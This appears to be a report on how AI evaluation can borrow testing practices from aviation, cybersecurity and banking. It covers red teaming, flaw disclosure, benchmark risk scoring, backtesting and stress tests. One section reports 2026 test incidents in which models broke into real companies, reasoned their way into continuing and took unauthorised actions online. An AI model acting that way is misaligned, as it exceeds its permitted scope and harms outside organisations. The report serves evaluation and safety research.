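The fields that AI evaluation might copy test in different ways. In December 2024, Microsoft brought together independent experts on eight of these fields, and Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) summarises the results. The eight fields fall roughly into three groups.

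| Approach | Fields | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Strict testing before release | Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals | Strong assurance, but expensive and slow to adapt |
| Adaptive testing | Cybersecurity, bank stress testing | Tests may serve mainly to reveal risks, not to trigger enforcement |
| Rules tailored to each use | Genome editing, nanoscience | Risks are hard to assess until someone has a particular use in mind |

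Experts in all eight fields said that policymakers had to trade off aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. They also warned that early choices are hard to undo. In pharmaceuticals, for example, an emphasis on testing before approval may weaken monitoring afterwards.

Microsoft finds genome editing and nanoscience especially instructive for general-purpose AI because the risks of all three vary so much with the application. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that sells AI. Strict testing before release would probably cost Microsoft money and delay its products, while rules for each use could leave much of the testing to its customers. But the company published the experts' case studies separately, so readers can check its conclusions against them. It also says both models and complete systems need testing. A longer white paper adds recommendations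 for policymakers.

### Conditions for borrowing a practice

These cases suggest that a testing practice from another field is likely to work for AI under four conditions, all of which are hard to meet with general-purpose AI.

Regulators can test a drug against an illness because the manufacturer names the illness. Developers of generative AI often deliberately leave the range of uses open, and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues blame this for vague targets such as "general intelligence". Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* makes a similar point about the variety of inputs, outputs and uses. Without a stated use, nobody can say which failures matter or whether the test conditions were realistic.

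Harm from an AI system can be harder to notice than a car crash. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place might never learn that a chatbot was at fault, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The developers of the healthcare algorithm faced a related difficulty because they could easily observe what patients cost but not how much care they needed. Kroll and colleagues point out that harm proves a system has failed, but a system with no known harm may still be unsafe.

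Carmakers can crash-test a few cars and draw conclusions about thousands of nearly identical ones, but AI systems are less stable. A company can change a model, its instructions or its tools after the test, and even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently each time. Slow tests, such as the Oxford study of medical chatbots, may also produce results about models that have already been replaced.

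**Evaluation needs a body able to act on the results.** Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests when it discovered the break-ins, but the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary test is if a company's leaders release the product whatever the result.

Kroll and colleagues describe a partial solution that large technology companies already use to keep their services running. Managers and engineers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. For example, a target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a team has used up its budget, it is expected to delay new features. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so has some downside for them. The system works partly because downtime loses the company money.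 Kroll and colleagues think the pressure has to come from outside, for instance from regulation, when safety conflicts with a company's interests.

An organisation that adopts an AI system can often create these conditions itself. A hospital could limit a chatbot to booking appointments, insist on a fixed version, record missed and mistaken bookings, and give a named manager the power to switch it off. It could then borrow much more from medical or aviation testing than the developer of the underlying model could. Some practices need fewer of these conditions. Searching for security weaknesses, for example, can be useful even if the product changes next month, as long as someone fixes what the testers find.

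### Can a model itself be a source of hazard?

Kroll and colleagues reject questions of risk "from AI", by which they mean treating AI as a disaster in itself or worrying about hypothetical future inventions. They give several reasons:

- Harm arises when components interact in a particular system, so asking whether a model is dangerous by itself leaves out most of the causes.
- Engineers have long dealt with software that behaves in surprising ways. Treating AI as completely new encourages developers to ignore what they learned.
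- Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now, many of them in groups that were already marginalised.
- It also gives technical experts too much authority over questions that concern everyone.

Others think a sufficiently capable model can be a source of hazard, though its surroundings matter too. Carlucci and colleagues study "loss of control", which they define for AI used inside a company as people being unable to reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm. They use the systems methods that Kroll and colleagues recommend. They think a model that can alter a company's code, and perhaps its own training and testing, creates risks that analysts should examine before an accident.

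Both sides can find support in the 2026 incidents. Anthropic at first described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and it still believes they would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain because the same partner had built all four tests.

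By September, Anthropic had concluded that the open connection had exposed a separate failure in the models, which had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. In a different test, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it access deliberately, so a misconfigured network cannot explain that case.

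Anthropic also put several models through a simulated version of its tests, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The models faced similar situations, so much of this difference probably comes from the models. The percentages are a weaker guide to real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that caused harm had also correctly written that the situation was fake in some way.

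The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a hazard analysis can include a model's tendency to ignore limits alongside an open network and a missing monitor. Kroll and colleagues are right that a model's tendencies alone do not determine the harm, but the incidents weaken their case for setting aside risk "from AI". Developers can measure a tendency to act recklessly before they know everywhere customers will use the model, and they have good reason to do so if other safeguards might fail.

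The incidents show why evaluators should vary both the model and its surroundings, although they do not settle the two sides' disagreement about where to spend limited time and money. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the same model went ahead much less often.

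## Which evaluation practices from cybersecurity suit AI systems?

Cybersecurity's methods for finding weaknesses suit AI systems well, but its methods for counting, ranking and closing them need more adaptation. Security specialists mostly agree on what a break-in is, while people often disagree about what makes an AI system's answer harmful.

| Practice | What it does in security | What changes with AI |
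|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Sets out what needs protection, from whom and against what | Harm can occur without an attacker |
| Red teaming | Authorised testers imitate an attacker | Someone has to judge whether an output is harmful |
| Rewards for flaws | Companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses | One bad answer may be an ordinary error |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder tells the vendor first and publishes later | The two may disagree about what the system should do |
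| Legal protection | Good-faith testers need not fear lawsuits | Testers can also lose the accounts they need |
| Shared databases | Each known flaw gets one public identifier | Several partial databases exist, with different categories |
| Severity scores | A number shows how serious a flaw is | Severity depends heavily on the deployment context |

### Threat modelling

A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and what those attackers can do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, propose a version for AI that specifies what counts as a successful attack, how likely attackers are to have each harmful goal, and the conditions they work under.

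Suppose a company fears that people will use its chatbot to write false notices about polling places. It might count an attack as successful if the notice could fool a voter. Its test requests should cover different kinds of false notice, roughly in proportion to how often people are likely to want them. It might limit testers to an ordinary account and ten attempts.

Evaluation that starts from an attacker can miss harm that nobody intends. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The lawyers were not attacking anything. A hazard analysis is more likely to cover such cases because it starts from the harm.

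### How red teaming changed

In security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would. Success is usually easy to recognise, because the testers either reach their target, such as a protected file, or do not.

AI developers use the term more broadly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test released systems for many kinds of flaw, sometimes without the developer's consent. These testers may know nothing about breaking into networks. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recommends testers from a mix of professions, ideologies and regions, since a lawyer and a nurse will notice different problems. AI models can also act as testers.

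Success in red teaming AI systems now usually depends on someone's judgement. In August 2024, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues judged reports from hackers testing the language model OLMo at the DEF CON conference. The judges found that an answer's harmfulness could depend on why the user wanted it. Cultures also differ, for example over whether certain depictions of religious figures are acceptable. The NIST pilot avoided some of this difficulty by giving its red teamers explicit rules to break.

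### Why a count of successes is not a rate of harm

Developers often report an attack success rate, and readers may take it as a measure of how dangerous a system is. But the rate depends on how many attempts the testers make. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. A request that works in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the reported rates cannot show which method was better.

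Counting success over many attempts is a reasonable way to model a determined attacker, while counting it on a single attempt is closer to what a casual user would do. Both can be valid, so evaluators need to decide which of these people they are worried about before they compare systems.

Results also depend on which requests a study uses. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

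Errors by an automated judge can distort the comparison further, as they did with demeaning language. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each produce forbidden outputs half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's outputs. Its labels still give success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of errors on the two systems.

The harm a system causes depends on more than a red team's success rate, however accurately that rate is measured. Suppose a red team succeeds with 40 of 100 requests, and one in 10,000 real conversations contains a similar request. If real users succeed as often as the testers did, the system will produce a forbidden output in about four of every 100,000 conversations. How much harm follows depends on what people do with those outputs. Most might go unused, or a single one might help someone commit a serious crime.

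Red teaming is good at proving that a problem can occur. One successful attempt is enough, and the developer can then look for the cause without knowing how common the problem is.

### Rewards for reported flaws

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security weaknesses. The DEF CON event was a bug bounty for OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

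The judges at first rejected many reports for containing only a single bad output. A language model will sometimes make mistakes, so one example does not show that it fails systematically. This frustrated participants, and the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples alongside $500 for evidence of a general failure. Participants could mass-produce some kinds of example, so by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying $50 for attempts to get around the safeguards. One security engineer who had complained about the rules later collected good evidence of general failures and earned $2,350 in total.

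The organisers recorded every prompt and output, which made it harder for participants to report only the failures. They also learned from the reports that OLMo's separate safety filter was more permissive than they had expected, which a test of the model alone would not have revealed.

The event's main weakness was its narrow range of participants. Most were hackers, and most of their reports were about getting past safeguards. Parents or paralegals would probably have found different problems, and a company that wants their reports will need judges who understand parenting or legal work.

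### One report, from submission to retest

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, usually 90 days, and then publishes. Cattell and colleagues adapt this process to AI by redefining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer sets these out in a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose and limits.

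One of the DEF CON reports shows how much depends on that document. A participant with a background in policy research found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and sent the evidence to a panel that included OLMo's developers.

The panel then had to decide whether this behaviour was a flaw. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, which could include legal advice. Another of the institute's documents ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it. The panel accepted the report, and the developers added an explicit exclusion to the model card.

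McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues do not report a retest, and it is unclear what a retest should have checked. Under the original card, a tester could have checked whether OLMo's legal advice was now accurate. The revised card said people should not use OLMo for legal advice, but it did not promise that the model would refuse to give it. Another person who reported the same behaviour might be told it was out of scope, even though the model had not changed.

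McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues think the model card's new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, since someone using a chatbot built on OLMo may never see the card. Editing a document is also much cheaper than retraining a model, so developers have a reason to prefer it.

Cattell and colleagues suggest that if enough people use a model for something, such as legal advice, that use should come into scope whether or not the developer intended it. They also suggest that an independent panel hear appeals when a developer rejects a report. Both would help, but someone would have to decide how many people is "enough", and the developer usually holds the data on how people use the model.

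They also want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly, because a later version of a model can bring back an old problem. A retest needs many attempts. Suppose a model invents a court case in 10% of its answers to a question. Ten answers will contain no invented case about 35% of the time, even if nobody has fixed the problem. A tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

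### Legal protection for researchers

Software companies have sometimes threatened or sued people who tested their products. In 2022, the US Department of Justice issued guidelines under which prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, meaning those who look for flaws to improve safety and take care to avoid harm.

AI researchers also risk losing access to the models they study, because they need an account to test most leading models. Companies' terms of service forbid many harmful requests, so a researcher who checks whether a model refuses them may be breaking the terms. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They ask companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from legal action if they follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical one,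 which would protect their accounts from suspension.

Malicious users could claim to be researchers. The proposal would address this by letting trusted universities or nonprofits decide whose accounts to protect, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The evidence of harm to research comes largely from the researchers who made the proposal and their colleagues, describing their own experiences. This evidence shows that the problem is real but not how many studies it has prevented.

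A company's promise of safe harbour cannot override criminal law. For example, possessing an image of child sexual abuse can be illegal even for someone who only wants to report that a model produced it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that few reporting systems give any guidance on this, and they say that safe harbour for good-faith researchers remains essential.

### Shared databases and severity scores

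Since 1999, the security field has given publicly known vulnerabilities shared identifiers, called CVEs. People can use them to check that they are discussing the same flaw, and related databases list the affected products and the type of weakness. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many AI flaws fall outside this definition. For example, an insulting answer from a chatbot does not clearly affect any of the three.

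AI has several databases of its own, but they are poorly coordinated. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for a model's name but not its version or how the user had accessed it, details a developer needs to reproduce the problem. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

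Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this duplication. A person fills in one form and chooses which developers, databases and security agencies receive it. The team consulted companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

Security teams also use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of each flaw. These scores have limits even for ordinary software. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) argues that teams deciding what to fix first also need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether their systems are exposed and what an attack would do to the business.

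The severity of a flaw depends even more on context for AI. An incorrect drug dose is a minor flaw in an app for writing novels and a severe one in an app used by a hospital. Some academics consulted for FLARE-AI also wanted to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. A model's developer could give a provisional severity score, but each organisation that deploys the model would need to reassess the score for its own users.

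### BenchRisk

Security-style risk assessment can also help evaluate benchmarks. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, adapted a NIST procedure for information security to create BenchRisk. They replaced the list of threats to a computer system with 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, and added 196 possible mitigations.

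Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and a likelihood that starts at 1:

risk = severity × likelihood

For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts such testing, and BenchRisk estimates that this makes the failure 70% less likely. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five categories and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark has dealt with every known risk.

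| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 |

All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one category. The worst results were for longevity, or whether a benchmark remains trustworthy over time. Only the top two in the table scored above 28. Academic researchers usually publish their questions so that others can repeat their work, but developers can then train models on them. Sixteen benchmarks also did nothing about the risk of defining a task too broadly to cover properly.

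The scores are less precise than they look, because experts estimated the severities and the effects of the mitigations. Five reviewers separately assessed one benchmark, and all five agreed on only 117 of the 196 mitigations. AILuminate, the top scorer, also shares an author with BenchRisk. Future scores will rely on what benchmark developers say about their own practices, and developers won't have to provide evidence.

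BenchRisk is most useful as a checklist for people who design benchmarks or rely on them. It rewards keeping the questions secret, which prevents developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking their quality.

### Do more reported flaws mean more safety?

In 2026, AI made it much easier to find weaknesses in ordinary software, which offers a way to test this claim. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites the security company VulnCheck's count of 100,222 vulnerabilities published by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of vulnerabilities, a share VulnCheck describes as stable.

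If the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited was 1.4% in both years, the number exploited still rose from about 670 to about 1,400. *Google* (Greig, 2026), an article for the news site The Record, reports much lower counts from Google's analysts, but they also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. These figures do not show that people became safer as reports increased, or that reporting flaws caused more attacks. Attackers have AI tools too, and might have done more damage if defenders had found fewer flaws.

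Finding a flaw protects people only if someone fixes it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets security researchers use its models to look for weaknesses in software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a VulnCheck review of the project's public ledger. At the start of November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that the software's maintainers had received but not fixed, so about 4% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger had gained 4,613 public entries since early September but only 15 fixes.

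The ledger probably understates how much people have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. That is still only about one in eight, although maintainers may not have had time to deal with the newest reports.

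Checking the reports takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. By November, outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Results were much worse for cURL, a tool for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still to assess. One project cannot disprove the overall rate, but it shows how much time false reports can take up.

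AI can also write fixes, with mixed results. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely produced a complete fix without unwanted changes to the software. Their patches often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check their fixes.

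From 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time maintainers have before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline presses maintainers to act before attackers find the flaw, but if they miss the deadline, publication could help attackers exploit the unfixed flaw.

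A company that hosts its own AI model can repair a flaw for every user at once, while the owners of ordinary software often have to install updates themselves. But the repair may require retraining the model, and outsiders often cannot tell which version they are testing. Counting the fixes that pass a retest, and recording how long each one took, would therefore be a better measure of an AI system's safety than counting reports.

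## Which evaluation practices from finance suit AI systems?

Banks' controls on their use of models suit AI systems well, especially for an organisation that deploys a system someone else built. Backtesting, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened, suits fewer systems, because people must be able to observe the outcomes and agree on which ones count as errors. Stress tests are easy to borrow, but someone has to invent realistic scenarios. Regulators have also begun to supervise tests of AI in real use, though the main British programme has not yet published its evaluation.

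### How banks control their models

In banking, a "model" is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a formula for scoring loan applicants. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explains how to manage the risks of using such models. The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is the US regulator that supervises national banks. Bankers usually call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. It defines model risk as the potential for harm when a bank relies on a model's output that is wrong or misuses output that is right.

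To control this risk, a bank keeps an inventory of its models and ranks them by how much damage a mistake could do. It has each model validated by staff who neither built it nor use it, normally before its first use, and they keep checking it afterwards. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should stop using the model, or use it only under tight limits, until the deficiencies are fixed.

The validators need enough expertise to find a flaw, a reason to report it and enough influence to get it fixed. An expert whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks a reason to report flaws, and a junior analyst whom managers can ignore lacks the influence to get them fixed. The regulators did not want banks to rely on the model's users instead, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending team that earns commission on every loan may not complain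 about a model that approves too many.

The same controls could apply to a chatbot that a bank buys from an AI company. The inventory would record its version, who is responsible for it, and what it may read and do. A chatbot that can move money would rank as higher risk than one that only gives branch opening hours. Staff from another department would test the bank's chatbot and have the authority to keep it off the website.

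SR 11-7 also says that banks should track whether overriding a model leads to better results. The same check could help interpret the edits that doctors at Intelehealth make to an AI's suggestions. If the edits consistently improve diagnoses, the AI needs work; otherwise, the doctors may be editing too much.

When a bank adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. A company could do this whenever its supplier updates an AI model, provided the supplier keeps the old version available.

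### The guidance in force in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April. Banks still keep inventories of their models and have independent experts challenge those models. They rank models by "materiality", which combines a model's purpose with how much the bank's decisions depend on it. Under the new guidance, when a supplier keeps its code or data secret, the bank should still validate the product and monitor its results.

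The revised guidance is less demanding in some respects. It lets banks decide when to review each model, whereas the 2011 version called for a review at least once a year. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can act on their own, because they are new and changing quickly. It still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine learning model that scores loan applications. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded systems remain subject to regulators' general expectations about risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.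 In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

Rapid change is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it also makes independent checks more important. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a recent executive order. The OCC suggests ranking each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

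The OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published similar questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

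### Backtesting an error rate

Banks that trade investments estimate their "value at risk", which in the standard test is a loss they should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions, or days with a larger loss. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced three zones for judging this count in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

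The Basel Committee now calls the middle zone amber. A green result does not in itself suggest a problem, an amber result is inconclusive, and a red result almost certainly means the model is faulty. Bad results also increase the capital the bank must hold. In the Committee's table, the multiplier used to calculate that capital rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten.

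Evaluators could use the same zones for an AI system. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives a wrong answer in 1% of conversations, and auditors check 250 conversations chosen at random. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is:

C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* conversations contain the errors. The chance of a green result is the sum of the chances for zero to four errors.

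| True error rate | Green (0–4 errors) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

If the company's claim is true, the auditors will find five or more errors about 11% of the time, so five errors are a reason to look further, not proof that the claim is false. A green result is weak evidence that the claim is true, because a chatbot with three times the claimed error rate would get one about one time in eight, and a chatbot with twice the claimed rate would get one almost half the time.

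Checking more cases would help. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the rule, uses the same kind of calculation to set boundaries for other sample sizes. If auditors checked 1,000 conversations and investigated at 15 errors or more, they would wrongly suspect an accurate company about 8% of the time. They would miss a 2% error rate about 10% of the time and a 3% rate less than once in 1,000 audits, but they would have to read four times as many conversations.

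### When the count misleads

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a chatbot's errors often come in groups. If its instructions contain an outdated fee, it will quote that fee to everyone who asks about it.

Suppose the 250 conversations fall into 50 groups of five, and the chatbot gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. One bad group is enough for an amber result. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would leave the green zone 39% of the time instead of 11%, while one with a 3% rate would stay in it 22% of the time instead of 13%. Clustering therefore makes the test worse at both clearing good systems and catching bad ones. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended that banks check whether exceptions cluster, and AI auditors could do the same by sorting errors by topic.

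The calculation also assumes stable conditions. If an update raises a chatbot's error rate from 1% to 5% halfway through the 250-conversation audit, the auditors should expect 7.5 errors, the same number as from a chatbot with a steady rate of 3%. The total would therefore understate how often the current version makes mistakes. Auditors can separate the results by version, but then they have only 125 conversations for each. A busy chatbot can produce 250 conversations in minutes, whereas a bank needs a year to accumulate 250 trading days. However, a sample from one quiet morning would not show how the chatbot performs on a busy evening.

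Banks can also recognise exceptions more easily. A trading desk can compare each day's loss with the model's figure, while a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a chatbot's answer was wrong. If reviewers miss half the errors, a chatbot with a true error rate of 3% will appear to have a rate of 1.5% and get a green result 68% of the time.

A simple count also ignores severity, so giving the wrong opening time counts the same as sending someone's savings to a stranger. Auditors could set a separate limit for serious errors, but a small audit is unlikely to find rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious error, a sample of 250 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

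### Stress testing

Backtesting covers only conditions that have already occurred. In a stress test, evaluators simulate severe but plausible conditions. Regulators use stress tests to find out whether a bank could survive a deep recession. Banks can also stress-test a single model by giving it extreme inputs to learn where it becomes unreliable. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested changing several inputs at once, since inputs may interact in unexpected ways.

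For a bank's customer-service chatbot, a suitable scenario might be a failure of the bank's app on payday. Ten times as many customers as usual write in, mostly about the outage, while the chatbot's reference documents still describe the app as working. The staff who normally take over difficult cases have a queue several hours long. Criminals send customers fake links to "restore" their accounts, and some customers ask the chatbot whether the links are genuine.

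Testers could run this scenario on a copy of the system, with staff playing the customers. They would record how often the chatbot gives outdated advice or approves a fake link, and how long a customer who cannot pay for medicine waits to reach a person. A benchmark of ordinary banking questions would cover little of this.

For a fraud detection system, the scenario could combine a holiday sale with a change in how criminals operate. Suppose the system normally checks one million payments a day and flags 1,000 of them (0.1%), and staff can review 2,000 a day. During the sale, the number of payments doubles, and unusual shopping raises the share flagged to 0.5%. Staff now face 10,000 alerts a day and can review only a fifth of them. The bank must either hold up thousands of honest payments or let some fraud through.

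Evaluators should decide before a stress test which results would be unacceptable. Otherwise, managers may dismiss a bad result by calling the scenario too extreme. A stress test shows what could happen under certain conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. It can also miss dangers nobody imagined, so evaluators should draw on past incidents and consult the people who deal with customers every day.

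### Live testing with a regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, lets some of them test AI in real-world conditions under its supervision. These firms also get help from Advai, the FCA's technical partner, according to Towers (2026), who leads the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each.

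The first group started in October 2025. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026), the group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and its projects included helping people resolve debts and giving financial advice. The second group began testing in April 2026, with uses such as detecting money laundering and letting AI agents make payments. FF News lists Barclays, Experian and UBS among its members.

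The tests cover more than the AI model. *Live Updates*, a website that tracks financial regulation, says applicants should be ready to document a system's risks, human oversight and controls, as well as the model. It lists three phases: discovery, validation of the firm's evaluation framework, and testing of the AI system.

The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so the programme's results are not yet available. The FCA (2026) also promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of 2026.

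Even good results would need careful interpretation, because the firms applied to take part and received help that others will not have. The FCA also wants to speed up the adoption of AI, so it has a reason to want the tests to go well. The evaluation would be more useful if it described the systems that firms changed or abandoned, and what the firms found that ordinary testing had missed.

### From bankers' accounts to test scenarios

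Before testing a system, evaluators need scenarios that resemble people's work. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene et al., 2026) describes how researchers from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University developed such scenarios for finance. They spoke to 17 specialists from the US industry, including people from some of its largest institutions. The specialists received a worksheet in advance and discussed their main uses of AI in meetings that usually lasted about an hour.

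The table shows the worksheet's six parts, with a possible entry for software that drafts credit memos, the documents that set out the case for or against a loan.

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Use case | Draft a credit memo from a company's accounts |
| Sector | Financial services, business lending |
| Users | Loan officers directly; loan applicants indirectly |
| Intended outcomes | Faster memos, with the same standard for every applicant |
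| Expected impacts | Less time spent drafting; a risk of leaving out a debt |
| Measures | Drafting time; share of figures that match the accounts |

The discussions produced six uses: credit memos, cyber defence, software development, combining evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, and support for call-centre staff. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 expand these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and short descriptions, then added the users, benefits, risks and measures, and finally wrote a story and a goal for the testers. Two researchers checked everything after each step, so they could reject an unrealistic idea before the model built a whole scenario around it. The team revised its instructions to the model where necessary.

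All six uses were internal to the banks, so the scenarios would be a poor starting point for testing a customer-service chatbot. The specialists stressed that banks "can't get it wrong" with customers, and may have been reluctant to discuss riskier uses. The AI model also supplied most of the detail in the scenarios, which averaged about 18 per use, so a scenario can sound realistic to a researcher but omit something a loan officer would notice.

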